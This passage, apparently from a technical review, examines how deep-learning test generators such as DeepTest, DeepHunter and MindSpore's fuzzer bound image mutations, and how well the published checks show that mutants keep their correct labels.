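DeepTest compares the model's mean squared error on the unchanged images with its error over all images changed with one particular setting, such as a rotation of 12 degrees. If the two errors differ by more than a threshold, ε, DeepTest ignores every failure found with that setting. Tian and colleagues tried ε values from 0.01 to 0.05 and used 0.03 for their main results. This ε is unrelated to TensorFuzz's cap on pixel changes.

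DeepTest checks each mutant against λ but uses ε to accept or discard a whole setting. A smaller ε makes the bounds tighter in practice. For example, the 30-degree rotation remains in the published range but contributes no failures if the ε filter rejects it.

The filter is reasonable if the model is good. If a rotation changes the correct steering angle, a good model changes its prediction too, so its error against the old labels goes up. The filter then removes that setting, whose labels are no longer correct.

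But the error also rises if the labels are still correct and the model steers badly. The filter can't distinguish between these two cases because it uses only the model's outputs and the old labels. Which tests it treats as fair therefore depends on the accuracy of the model being tested.

For example, suppose a model has an MSE_orig of 0.01, and the tester uses Tian and colleagues' main values, λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. The tester brightens 1,000 images without hiding the road, so all the labels remain correct. On some of these images, the model's angle is now wrong by 12.5 degrees, which is a squared error of 0.25. On the others, its mean squared error stays at 0.01.

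| Images with a 12.5-degree error | Mean squared error for this setting | Failures reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.022 | 50 |
| 125 | 0.040 | 125 |
| 150 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0 |

The number of reported failures rises to 125 and then drops to zero because the mean squared error has passed 0.04. A model that steers wrongly on every brightened image therefore has zero reported failures, the same as a model that handles all of them correctly.

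There is also a general limit on the failures that can survive the filter. Each failure contributes a squared error of more than λ · MSE_orig, and the mean for an accepted setting can't exceed MSE_orig + ε. The share of mutants that fail under an accepted setting must therefore satisfy

$$\text{share of failures} < \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}} + \varepsilon}{\lambda \cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}}$$

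In the example this is 0.04 / 0.05 = 80%. The filter allows fewer failures when each one is worse, which is why the actual limit in the table is only 12.5%. This is a drawback in a tool meant to find dangerous steering errors.

### Where the filter fits the problem badly

Tian and colleagues' reason for the filter applies to geometric changes but not to moderate changes in brightness, contrast or blur, which leave the road where it was. They expect the steering angle to stay about the same under any lighting conditions and under blurring. For these changes, the filter is useful only if the setting is strong enough to make the road unreadable. At weaker settings, it can only remove real failures.

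The filter can also accept an unfair setting. If a shift to the right means that the car should steer differently, but the model's output doesn't change, the error measured against the old labels stays the same. The setting then passes, and DeepTest counts the model's wrong answers as correct. A setting may also preserve the labels for images of straight roads but not for images of bends. A shift of (50, 50) passed the filter for Epoch, yet Tian and colleagues show a mutant made with it as an example of a false failure.

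The results are also hard to compare between models, since a setting can pass the filter for one and fail it for another. At λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, rotation produced 13 failures on Epoch and none on Chauffeur or Rambo. Chauffeur and Rambo may have handled the rotated images well, or so badly that the filter removed the rotations. Tian and colleagues don't list the accepted settings, so the failure counts alone don't show which happened.

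### Guided search

In a separate experiment, DeepTest combines changes and uses neuron coverage to decide which of the resulting images to keep. Each attempt applies two randomly chosen changes in sequence, with random parameters. If the new image activates a neuron that no earlier image has activated, DeepTest saves it as a test image and also puts it on a stack, from which it is later taken and given two more changes. The scripts abandon an image after ten attempts in a row without new coverage.

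As in DeepXplore, the bounds therefore limit each change but not the sum of the changes.

The paper gives the same parameter table for this experiment as for the single changes. However, the guided-search scripts in ARiSE-Lab's release use different ranges, which run in both directions. The table shows what happens if a chain repeats the strongest value of one change.

| Change | Range for one application | Effect of repeating the strongest value |
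| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | −30 to 29 degrees | The road is upside down after 6 applications |
| Translation | −50 to 49 pixels on both axes | The whole frame is black after 10 |
| Brightness | −21 to 20 | The whole frame is black after 13 |
| Contrast | Gain of 0.1 to 1.9 | The brightest possible pixel is at about 3 out of 255 after 2 |
| Shear | −0.5 to 0.4 | The slant equals the strongest single shear in the paper after 2 |
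| Scale | 0.5 to 1.9 | The width and height are a quarter of the original after 2 |

Some single attempts already produce a nearly black image. A gain of 0.1 reduces a white pixel to about 26, and if the second change lowers brightness by 21, the brightest pixel has a value of about 5.

A long run of extreme values in one direction is unlikely, because the search picks parameters at random and opposite changes can cancel out. For rotation, the standard deviation of one random angle is 17.3 degrees. After three independent rotations, the standard deviation of the total tilt is 17.3 × √3 = 30 degrees, so a tilt as large as the published maximum is not unusual.

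Transformations can permanently remove detail from an image even when their parameters cancel out. If the search shifts an image 40 pixels to the right and later 40 pixels back, the road returns to its old position, but a strip along the edge stays black because its pixels left the frame. Similarly, if a high gain pushes different grey levels to 255, lowering the gain later does not restore the differences between them. A limit on the sum of the parameters would not account for these losses.

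When a mutant adds new coverage, the scripts also save the two kinds of change that produced it and use them first in later attempts. A successful rotation is therefore likely to be followed by another, often of the same image.

The search produced 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo from 100 seed images each. Rambo reads three consecutive frames at a time, so its 864 images may be 288 groups of three. If so, every model would average between two and three accepted mutants per seed image, and most chains would be fairly short. Some chains are probably long, because new neurons are easiest to find at the start of a run and the first few seed images may account for many of the mutants. Every accepted mutant must activate at least one new neuron, so the number of neurons limits the length of a chain, but this limit is very loose for Epoch, which has 2,500 neurons.

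Chauffeur's mutants accumulate changes more slowly than the paper's description implies. In each attempt, the Chauffeur script applies the second change to the image as it was before the first, so it keeps only the second change. The Epoch and Rambo scripts keep both.

Rambo's script creates a different problem by giving the three frames neighbouring parameter values, such as shears of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each value lies within the range, but the bottom row of the image jumps by 48 pixels from one frame to the next. Rambo steers by the differences between frames, so its input contains a sudden sideways movement that a camera on a moving car would hardly ever record. This may partly explain why 666 of the 820 failures from guided search at λ = 5 came from Rambo. A tester would need a separate bound on the difference between frames to prevent these jumps.

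### Changes exempt from the filter

Tian and colleagues don't apply the ε filter to guided search because each mutant there combines several changes, so there is no single setting to accept or discard. Yet the check matters more for these mutants than for the others, because a chain of changes can alter an image much more than any single setting allows. DeepHunter addresses this by allowing only one affine transformation per chain.

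Rain and fog are exempt for a different reason, namely that they should not change the correct steering angle. This is true of light rain, but thick fog may hide the road, and the model is then expected to predict a steering angle that a human driver couldn't determine either. The parameter table has no entry for fog density or the amount of rain, so neither effect has a published bound.

Epoch's results show that the exemption for fog could matter. Tian and colleagues report that Epoch's error was 0.10 on the original images, 0.13 with rain and 0.18 with fog. If these are mean squared errors, fog raises the error by 0.08 and would fail the filter even at 0.05, the loosest value they tried. If they are the square roots of mean squared errors, fog raises the mean squared error by 0.18² − 0.10² = 0.022 and would pass at 0.03.

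DeepTest reported 6,339 failures on the three models at λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. About 5% of them (330) came from single changes that passed the filter, and the rest came from fog, rain and guided search.

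## How does DeepHunter limit a sequence of changes?

Like DeepTest's guided search, DeepHunter creates mutants by applying a chain of random changes to an image, but it also limits the chain's total effect. A chain can include at most one affine transformation and any number of pixel-value transformations. DeepHunter compares each new mutant with a stored reference image so that small pixel-value changes can't add up unnoticed.

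### Why a safe range for one rotation fails for several

Six rotations of 30 degrees, each within the range of DeepTest's guided search, turn a road upside down, because rotations about the same point add up:

$$R(q_1)\,R(q_2) = R(q_1 + q_2)$$

Shifts add up in the same way, while scale factors multiply. Scaling a 20-pixel-tall digit to 80% five times shrinks it to less than 7 pixels.

Random rotations partly cancel each other out, but coverage guidance reduces this effect. A digit rotated back to nearly upright probably activates much the same neurons as the seed image, so DeepHunter tends to discard it. A strongly tilted digit is more likely to activate new neurons and stay in the pool for further changes.

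The test oracle adds to the problem because it would report some correct answers as failures. A weak model may misread a 6 tilted by 40 degrees, which is a real error. A very good model answers "6" until the rotation turns the digit into a 9, then correctly answers "9", and DeepHunter would report that too. With unlimited rotations, a larger share of the failures reported for better models would therefore be false.

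### One affine transformation per chain

*Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, a short 2019 paper about DeepHunter by Xie, Chen and colleagues, lists four pixel-value transformations and four affine ones. A sequence can use pixel-value transformations repeatedly, but it can include only one affine transformation, applied once.

To apply this rule, DeepHunter keeps two things with every image in its pool: a reference image, and a note of whether the chain already contains an affine transformation. For a seed image, the reference is the seed image itself. One round then works roughly as follows:

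1. DeepHunter picks a transformation at random, from all eight if the chain has no affine transformation yet, and otherwise from the four pixel-value ones.
2. It picks a random parameter value from the range for that transformation and changes the image.
3. It compares the mutant with the reference image and discards the mutant if the difference is too large.
4. If the transformation was affine, it replaces the reference image with a transformed one.
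5. It runs the model. If the answer has changed, it reports a failure and the chain ends. If not, the mutant joins the pool, provided that it adds coverage.

The cap works for chains of any length, and it is easy to implement because the tool only has to store one yes-or-no value. Its main drawback is that it rules out many harmless mutants. Handwritten digits often lean to one side and sit slightly off centre, but DeepHunter can't both shear and shift the same digit. It also can't rotate a digit by 20 degrees and then by −15, although the result would be tilted by only 5 degrees.

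A tool could allow these combinations by tracking the total transformation. Any sequence of affine transformations is equivalent to a single one, whose matrix is the product of the individual matrices (with a third row of 0, 0, 1 added to each so that they can be multiplied). The tool could store this product with each mutant and check its total rotation, scale and shift against the ranges. Applying the combined matrix directly to the seed image would also preserve parts of the image that would otherwise be lost when one step moves them out of the frame and a later step moves them back.

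### The pixel rule

DeepHunter's check on pixel changes combines L0 and L∞ distance. For a reference image *r* and a mutant *x′*, the rule is

$$
\begin{cases}
L_\infty(r, x') \le 255 & \text{if } L_0(r, x') < \alpha \cdot \text{size} \\
L_\infty(r, x') < \beta \cdot 255 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where size is the number of pixels in the image, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. No pixel can change by more than 255 grey levels, so the first line allows everything. A mutant may therefore differ from its reference in a few pixels by any amount, or in any number of pixels by a small amount.

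The 2018 paper gives no values for α and β, and the tool paper doesn't mention the pixel rule. Values of 0.02 and 0.2 appear in MindSpore's *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing 源代码*, the source code of a Huawei fuzzer that cites DeepHunter as its reference. DeepHunter may not have used these values, so the calculations below are only illustrations.

For an MNIST digit, α × size is 0.02 × 784 = 15.68. If 15 or fewer pixels change, they may take any value. If 16 or more change, each must change by less than 0.2 × 255 = 51 grey levels.

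Suppose DeepHunter brightens the whole digit by 30 levels. The mutant passes because 30 is less than 51. If DeepHunter then adds another 30, the black background is 60 levels brighter than in the reference image, so it discards the new mutant, even though that mutant is only 30 levels brighter than the previous one. A second step of up to 20 levels would have passed. The total brightening stays at 50 levels or less however long the chain is, a kind of limit that DeepXplore lacks. This β would accept the weaker half of DeepTest's ten brightness settings, but only the weakest of its ten contrast settings for a photograph that contains mid-grey pixels.

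The rule is much stricter about blur. If a white vertical stroke on black, 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, is averaged over blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, the white pixels along most of the stroke fall from 255 to 170 and the black ones next to them rise from 0 to 85. Each of these pixels changes by 85 levels, so the mutant fails the check even though the digit is still readable. The same blur might well pass on a photograph with soft edges, because L∞ measures the largest change to any pixel, and blur changes pixels most at sharp edges.

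The limit also changes abruptly between the two lines of the rule. A digit with 15 black pixels turned white is an acceptable mutant. Brightening one more pixel by a single grey level, an invisible change, makes it unacceptable, because 16 pixels have now changed and the 15 white ones break the 51-level limit.

As a result, a long chain can change either a few pixels by any amount or many pixels by at most 50 levels each. Once a mutant contains a dot that differs from the reference by more than 50 levels, almost any change in brightness, contrast or blur will break the rule, because such changes normally affect far more than 15 pixels of a digit. Once the whole image has become slightly brighter, no pixel can differ from the reference by more than 50 levels unless a later change undoes the brightening. DeepHunter therefore can't test a slightly dim digit with one white speck on it, which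 seems a fairly ordinary defect for a scanned page.

### What a few free pixels can do

Changing 15 pixels is enough to turn some digits into others. In a 4 with an open top, the gap between the two upright strokes might be six pixels wide. A bar two pixels thick would close it with 12 pixels and make the 4 look like a 9. Closing the lower left side of a 5 in the same way gives a 6. Both mutants satisfy the rule at α = 0.02, so a model that correctly classifies the new digit would produce a false failure.

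Noise that picks its pixels independently would practically never produce such a bar. But DeepHunter selects the mutants that add coverage and changes them again, so patterns can build up over a chain. *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*, a web page with mutants from the tool, includes a 3 that went through 14 steps before a final change made the model fail. By then, dots surrounded the digit in a shape like a dotted rectangle or a zero. The page presents this as an advantage of coverage guidance, since purely random changes would be very unlikely to produce such an image.

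It is debatable whether the model was wrong in any useful sense. Most people would probably still read the image as a 3 with dots around it, so the label still seems correct. It is less clear that the image is a valid input, because nothing in the digit reader's task suggests that digits come with dotted frames, although a paper form with a dotted box for each digit could produce something similar. The example also shows that structured patterns do occur, so the risk of a closed loop is more serious than the odds for independent noise would suggest.

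The pixel rule could exclude such a frame only if α were smaller. MNIST digits are at most 20 pixels tall and wide, so a frame just outside them contains 84 pixels. Fifteen white dots would mark it at intervals of five or six pixels. An α of 0.01 would let only 7 pixels change freely, which is too few for a recognisable frame but enough to close a gap with a line one pixel thick.

In larger images, the same α allows larger objects to appear or disappear. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and 2% of them is 1,003. This is enough to fill a 31 × 31 square with any content, which could completely cover a distant pedestrian or a small bird. A separate limit on how many changed pixels may touch each other would address both this and the closed loops, while still allowing scattered specks.

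### Why the reference image has to change

Moving the white stroke sideways by one pixel breaks the pixel rule. If DeepHunter kept comparing mutants with the original seed image after a shift, it would have to discard every later mutant in the chain. It avoids this by replacing the reference image with a transformed one, so that the rule measures only changes in pixel values.

The tool can make the new reference in two ways. If it uses the current mutant, earlier pixel changes no longer count towards the limits. A chain could then add 15 white dots, rotate the digit and add 15 more, or brighten it by 50 levels both before and after the rotation. If the tool instead applies the same rotation to the old reference image, the earlier changes still count. This second method seems better, but rotation usually places a pixel between the positions of the new grid and spreads its value over up to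 four neighbours. Fifteen white dots can therefore become several dozen grey ones, and the chain may break the rule without any new pixel-value change.

How DeepHunter checks the affine step itself is less clear. Taken literally, the 2018 pseudocode applies the pixel rule to every new mutant, including one that an affine transformation has just produced. If the rule compares that mutant with the old reference image, DeepHunter would reject even a one-pixel shift of most digits. Four of the eight transformations would then be nearly useless on MNIST, so this is very unlikely to be the intention.

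If the affine step is exempt, however, only its parameter range limits it. The rule would accept a 6 turned upside down as long as the rotation range included 180 degrees, and every later mutant would be compared with an upside-down reference. Label preservation therefore depends heavily on the ranges, but the tool paper doesn't give any. To reproduce DeepHunter's bounds, a tester would need the four affine ranges as well as α and β.

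### What "conservative" means here

In the tool paper, "conservative" means only that each chain has at most one affine transformation. Xie and colleagues set this limit because, in their experience, applying several in a row often produces invalid images. The term doesn't cover the transformation's strength, so a chain with a single extreme rotation would still count as conservative.

Neither the tool paper nor MindSpore's code defines an aggressive setting to compare with it. DeepHunter's command line has options for the coverage measure, the image selection method and the number of iterations, but none for the bounds, so testers have to edit the code to make the changes stronger.

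So "aggressive" has no fixed meaning for DeepHunter. A comparison of two settings would have to specify the number of affine transformations, their ranges, α and β, and preferably vary them one at a time. For instance, allowing two rotations instead of one gives the same maximum tilt as doubling the range of a single rotation, but two random rotations reach that maximum much less often.

### How MindSpore's fuzzer changed the rules

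These rules can easily change when someone else implements them. For example, the fuzzer in MindSpore, Huawei's machine learning framework, keeps the cap on affine transformations but extends it to other changes. An earlier release had the same eight transformations as DeepHunter, plus three attacks that use the model's gradient to look for errors. The later release has nine pixel-value transformations and six geometric ones, including "Curve", which isn't affine but falls under the same cap. In both releases, once a chain contains a geometric change or an attack, only pixel-value transformations can follow.

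Both releases, however, implement the pixel rule backwards. A comment in the code describes the rule correctly: a change to few pixels is always valid, and a change to many pixels is valid only if it is small. But the code below the comment applies the 51-level limit when few pixels have changed, and accepts any change of less than 256 levels when many have. The table shows the effect on an MNIST digit with pixel values from 0 to 255.

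| Change to the digit | DeepHunter's rule with α = 0.02, β = 0.2 | MindSpore's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One black pixel turned white | Accepted | Rejected |
| 15 black pixels turned white | Accepted | Rejected |
| 16 black pixels turned white | Rejected | Accepted |
| Whole image brighter by 30 levels | Accepted | Accepted |
| Whole image brighter by 60 levels | Rejected | Accepted |
| Black and white swapped throughout | Rejected | Accepted |

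So the check rejects a single white speck but allows the entire image to be replaced. Although the fuzzer's documentation cites DeepHunter, the fuzzer effectively counts failures with no limit on pixel changes.

Swapping the two cases back would not by itself restore DeepHunter's rule. MindSpore stores no reference image and compares each mutant only with the image it came from. Ten brightness steps of +30 would each pass the corrected check but together turn the whole digit white. The code also runs the check on geometric changes, so the corrected version would reject a one-pixel shift of a digit that the code currently accepts. The mistake may have survived from one release to the next partly because the reversed check lets rotations and shifts through, so the fuzzer appears to work.

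The scale of the pixel values causes another problem. The example in the documentation uses images with values from 0 to 1. If the transformations keep that scale, no pixel can change by more than 1, which is far below the limit of 51, so the check never rejects anything, whichever way round it is. If pixels are stored as 8-bit whole numbers, negative differences would wrap around. Brightening a pixel from 100 to 130 would then give a difference of 226, while darkening it from 130 to 100 would give the correct 30.

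The strengths in the documentation's example would also be well outside DeepHunter's limits at these constants. One of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method, shifts pixels in the direction that increases the model's error. The example lists maximum shifts of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which correspond to 51, 76 and 102 grey levels, so even the weakest can reach the limit. The example also lists rotations of 20 and 90 degrees, and a 90-degree rotation leaves every digit on its side.

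Users can also let the fuzzer choose the parameters automatically. MindSpore's *mindarmour.natural robustness.transform.image*, which documents the transformations, states that automatically chosen values for one brightness change "will preserve semantics of image". The documentation lists the option as off by default, and the fuzzing example switches it on or off at random for rotation. If the automatic choice replaces the listed angle, about a quarter of the example's rotations would still be exactly 90 degrees.

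MindSpore's fuzzer can also keep changing an image after the model has given a wrong answer. DeepHunter sets a failed mutant aside, but MindSpore's fuzzer puts any mutant that increases coverage back in the pool with the original seed image's label. If a 6 has turned into a 9, all the mutants made from it are still labeled "6", and the fuzzer counts each correct "9" as another error.

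## What reasons were given for the bounds, and did later checks support them?

| Tool | What it limits | Value | Measured from | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepXplore | Kind of change and pixel range | Uniform lighting, one rectangle or small dark patches; pixels from 0 to 255; no cap on the total | The previous step | A camera could produce the image |
| DeepTest | Each transformation parameter | For example, rotation by 3 to 30 degrees or 10 to 100 grey levels of added brightness | The seed image for single changes, the previous image in guided search | The changes imitate real driving conditions |
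| DLFuzz | L2 distance of mutants kept for further changes | Below 0.02 | The seed image | People can't see the change |
| TensorFuzz | L∞ distance (optional) | 0.4 in the 16-bit experiment | The seed image | The mutant plausibly keeps its class |
| DeepHunter | Affine transformations per chain, and pixel changes through α and β | One affine transformation; the 2018 paper gives no values for α and β | The stored reference image | An assumption that the meaning survives, and earlier use of the same transformations |

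Most of these reasons explain why a tool uses a certain kind of transformation, but not why its bounds have particular values. A reason can also support treating a transformed image as a valid input without supporting the assumption that its label stays the same. For example, a photograph of an upside-down 6 is realistic, but its correct label may be 9.

### Physical realism

Pei and colleagues justify DeepXplore's three kinds of image change by physical realism. This is sensible, since lenses get dirty and light levels vary, but that standard would allow even a completely white picture. It is also an odd standard for MNIST, whose digits have plain black backgrounds. A brightened digit on a grey background looks unlike any image in the dataset, although anyone can read it.

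DeepXplore has a stronger argument for its malware detection rules than for its lighting rule for images. When testing networks that classify Android apps as harmless or malicious, the tool may add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, but it may not delete entries or change the code. A malicious app therefore stays malicious however many entries the tool adds, so the rule needs no numerical limit. The lighting rule doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its correct label however much the lighting changes.

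Pei and colleagues chose the step size of 10 to find disagreements quickly and raise neuron coverage, not to keep images realistic. On ImageNet photographs, a step of 10 produced the first disagreement in 1.06 seconds, the fastest of the five sizes they tried. That result is not evidence that the changed images still match their original labels. Choosing a step size for speed may even favour settings that distort images more, since models probably disagree easily about badly distorted images.

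With these settings and 2,000 seed images per run, DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,996 disagreements for each of nine image models, 15,325 in total. Pei and colleagues don't report that anyone inspected the images. Comparing the models can't replace inspection because it doesn't reveal whether an image still shows a digit or a road.

DeepTest's transformations have a more concrete basis. Tian and colleagues list real accidents, including a self-driving Hyundai's crash in the rain during testing in 2014 and a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in which the camera missed a white truck against a bright sky. These accidents are good reasons to test rain and contrast, but they don't determine how much contrast is realistic or support a shear factor of −1.0.

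Tian and colleagues expect the steering angle to stay similar after geometric changes only for "affine transformations with small parameter values", but they never define "small". They add rain and fog with Photoshop filters, and concede that the resulting images may not be exactly reproducible in reality because factors such as the sun's position and the size of the raindrops are unpredictable. That seems a fairly minor problem for steering, since rain can look slightly fake without changing where the road appears in the image.

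### Invisible changes

People who can't tell a mutant from its seed image will give both the same label. This is the best of the five reasons for believing that mutants keep their seeds' labels. It also makes DLFuzz's test oracle sound, because when a model gives different labels to two images that look the same, at least one label must be wrong, even if the model misclassified the seed.

The drawback is that DLFuzz can't test a model on changes a person would notice, such as dusk or a dirty lens. Pei and colleagues reasonably object to invisible changes in general for this reason.

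The figure of 0.02 has less support than the idea behind it. Guo and colleagues say they keep the distance small so that nobody can perceive the change, but they don't report a test with viewers linking 0.02 to visibility. The limit also doesn't apply to reported mutants. The evidence that these mutants are nearly identical to their seed images comes from looking at them afterwards.

### A plausibly unchanged class

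When Odena and Goodfellow introduce TensorFuzz's cap, they say it helps to find mutants that are still plausibly of the same class as the seed image. For the 16-bit experiment, they claim only that nearly all images within 0.4 of a seed image have an unambiguous class.

The claim about unambiguous classes concerns validity, which is all the 16-bit experiment requires. TensorFuzz found disagreements for 70% of the seed images, but Odena and Goodfellow show only one of the mutants and don't report checking the rest. The claim is plausible for independent noise on high-contrast digits, and one person could test it by labeling a few hundred mutants in an afternoon. Until someone does, 0.4 is a weak precedent for a tool whose oracle depends on mutants keeping their original labels.

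### Assumption and precedent

Xie and colleagues assume that a suitably limited transformation keeps an image's meaning, and they cite earlier use of the same transformations. DeepTest had used seven of DeepHunter's eight transformations, but Tian and colleagues applied them to road scenes, where no rotation turns one named class into another. A rotation range that is harmless for road photographs could still be wide enough to turn a 6 into a 9.

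A bound copied from an earlier tool is also only as well supported as it was in that tool. DeepTest's ranges appear to come from ten equal steps of a convenient size, so citing them provides no measured evidence. The limit of one affine transformation has slightly better support because it rests on Xie and colleagues' own experience.

For the 2019 version of DeepHunter, Xie and colleagues report a validity ratio of up to 98%. They count a mutant as valid if it has the same meaning as its seed image, so the figure combines validity with label preservation. It is also their best result, and the average may be lower.

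Even 98% can leave many false failures if it describes all mutants and not just the reported ones. Suppose that a share *v* of the mutants keep their label and that the model gives a new answer on a share *f* of those. Suppose also that the model gives a new answer on every mutant whose meaning has changed, as a good model should if the image has become a different digit. The share of reported failures that are false is then

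$$\frac{1 - v}{(1 - v) + v f}$$

With *v* = 0.98, 17% of reported failures are false for a model that fails on 10% of the fair mutants, and 67% are false for a better model that fails on only 1% of them. A bound can therefore look safe in a sample of all the mutants even when most of the reported failures are false.

### Guo and colleagues' check of 366 mutants

Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 mutants that DLFuzz reported and found none whose identity had changed. This is the most reassuring result for any of the five tools, but the task was easy because they only had to see whether each image still showed the same digit.

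The sample is smaller than it looks. DLFuzz started from 20 seed images for each of six models, so the 366 mutants came from at most 120 different seed images, and mutants of the same seed image probably resemble each other. If a reviewer finds no changed labels among *n* independent images, the highest rate *r* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05$$

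This gives rates of about 0.8% for 366 images and 2.5% for 120. Both are low, but they are reliable only if the reviewers made no mistakes and the seed images were typical.

The check covers only the settings that Guo and colleagues used. If a user applies more changes or raises the distance limit, someone has to look at the new mutants.

### Tian and colleagues' check of 6,339 failures

Tian and colleagues reviewed all 6,339 failures that DeepTest reported at λ = 5 and ε = 0.03 and judged 130 (2.1%) to be false. The rate varies a lot between models and kinds of change. Each table cell gives the number of false failures, the number of reported failures and the resulting rate.

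| Source of the failures | Epoch | Chauffeur | Rambo | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single changes | 14 of 129 (10.9%) | 5 of 152 (3.3%) | 8 of 49 (16.3%) | 27 of 330 (8.2%) |
| Guided search | 0 of 65 | 3 of 89 (3.4%) | 43 of 666 (6.5%) | 46 of 820 (5.6%) |
| Rain | 0 of 64 | 12 of 650 (1.8%) | 11 of 27 (40.7%) | 23 of 741 (3.1%) |
| Fog | 0 of 135 | 6 of 201 (3.0%) | 28 of 4,112 (0.7%) | 34 of 4,448 (0.8%) |
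| Total | 14 of 393 (3.6%) | 26 of 1,092 (2.4%) | 90 of 4,854 (1.9%) | 130 of 6,339 (2.1%) |

(The paper's text gives 4,448 failures for rain and 741 for fog, but its tables have them the other way round. The tables are almost certainly right. If Rambo had only 27 failures in fog, 28 of them couldn't be false.)

The overall rate is low mainly because of Rambo's failures in fog, which make up 65% of all reports. Without them, the rate is 102 of 2,227, or 4.6%. The 8.2% figure for single changes is the most relevant for judging DeepTest's parameter ranges, because only those failures come from the published ranges.

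Even the 8.2% figure doesn't apply to the full parameter ranges, because the ε filter had already removed the settings that raised a model's error most. Rotation contributed only 13 of the 330 failures, so the check provides almost no evidence about whether a 30-degree rotation preserves the correct steering angle.

Tian and colleagues counted a failure as false when the model's output was safe, so their check also did not measure whether transformations preserved the label. If a shift changes the correct angle and the model gives an angle that is wrong for both the old and the new scene, the failure counts as genuine even though the label has changed. A failure on an image in which fog completely hides the road may also count as genuine if the model's angle looks dangerous.

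Some false failures are probably unrelated to the bounds. Rain doesn't change where the road is in the image, yet 11 of Rambo's 27 rain failures were false. The likely cause is the tolerance λ · MSE_orig, which is tightest for Rambo because Rambo has the lowest error on unchanged images, so even a small, harmless deviation is reported as a failure. Rain and fog account for 57 of the 130 false failures, so nearly half may be due more to the tolerance than to the strength of the change.

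### Who judged the images

In both cases, the tool's developers judged its output. Tian and colleagues call their inspection "subjective and approximate" and say they all reviewed the images and agreed on the false positives. Guo and colleagues say only that they checked the mutants. Neither paper reports using independent raters or how often reviewers agreed before any discussion.

This matters more for steering than for digits. Few people could tell from a single tilted photograph whether a steering angle 5 degrees from the label is safe. That also depends on the car's speed and on what happens in the next second, which a still image doesn't show. The reviewers knew that each image was a reported failure, which may have made them more inclined to see a failure.

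Both teams reviewed only reported failures. When a transformation changed the correct steering angle but the model kept the old one, DeepTest passed the mutant and nobody reviewed it. The rate of false failures could therefore be low even if the correct angle had changed for many of the mutants that passed.

Tian and colleagues also compare error rates to support the failures they report. The models' mean squared error against the human labels was 0.41 on the transformed images that broke the metamorphic relation and 0.035 on the corresponding seed images. This comparison is largely circular, because an image breaks the relation by having a large error against the original label. The error would be just as large if the transformation had changed the correct angle and the model had predicted the new one.

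### Retraining as indirect evidence

If many mutants had wrong labels, training a model on them should make it worse. Three of the papers report that retraining made models better:

- Pei and colleagues added 100 of DeepXplore's mutants, labelled by majority vote, to the 60,000 MNIST training images. After five more rounds of training, accuracy had improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images.
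- Guo and colleagues added 114 mutants to the training data of their three MNIST models and improved accuracy by up to 1.8%.
- Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with two thirds of a set of rain and fog images. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on unchanged images.

The MNIST results are weak evidence about whether the mutants' labels were correct. If ten of DeepXplore's 100 mutants had the wrong label, this would affect only about one in 6,000 training images, and the effect on accuracy would probably be too small to notice.

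Epoch's retraining used a larger share of altered images, so wrong labels should have done more harm. But Tian and colleagues randomly split images from one driving recording into training and test sets, and neighbouring frames in the recording look almost the same. Epoch may have learned the correct steering angle for a foggy test image from the frame just before it, even if the fog hid the road. The experiment also included no rotations, shifts or shears, so it can't support the ranges for those transformations.

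The indirect evidence for DeepXplore is better and comes from an experiment on corrupted training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on the normal MNIST data and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated mutants that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then searched for the training images most similar in structure to these mutants. This search identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

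The mutants must therefore still have looked a lot like real 9s. But these two networks had learned contradictory labels for 9s, so they probably disagreed after very small changes. Mutants generated with closely matched models may be far less recognisable.

### Outside checks with learned validity checkers

Two outside studies measured validity automatically with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it from them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary digits rebuilds ordinary digits well and unfamiliar images badly. A validity checker scores the quality of the rebuilt image and rejects the original if the score is worse than a threshold.

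Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. All three tools produced a significant number of images that the checker rejected. These images also inflated the coverage figures, which fits Harel-Canada and colleagues' finding that higher neuron coverage came with less natural inputs. Dola and colleagues built the validity score into the search so that the generator avoids such images.

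*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2023) compared five generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, on three classification tasks, using 220 human assessors as well as two automated checkers. The automated checkers accepted 84% of the generated images, but the images did not always keep their expected label. The checkers matched the human verdicts with 78% accuracy and performed worse on highly detailed images.

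Neither study ran DeepTest, TensorFuzz or DeepHunter, so neither tested the rotation ranges, the cap of 0.4 or the rule of one affine transformation. The 84% is an average over five generators and three tasks, so the rates for DeepXplore and DLFuzz may differ from it. No single rate could apply to DeepXplore in general, because the amount it changes an image depends on how soon the chosen models disagree.

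Because the checkers agreed with people on only 78% of images, the share that people would consider valid could differ substantially from the checkers' 84%. Suppose, for simplicity, that both figures described the same 100 images. The checkers would accept 84 and reject 16, and they would disagree with people on 22. If the checkers wrongly accepted all 22, people would consider only 62 images valid. If the checkers wrongly rejected all 16 and wrongly accepted 6, people would consider 94 valid.

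Automated checkers also can't show that a mutated image kept its label. If changing a few white pixels turns a 4 into an ordinary 9, an autoencoder trained on digits will reconstruct it well, and the checker will correctly accept it as a valid digit. Testing label preservation requires comparing what the mutant shows with what its seed image shows, and Riccio and Tonella's human judgements are more useful for this than the automated ones.

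### Could the checkers be wrong about DLFuzz?

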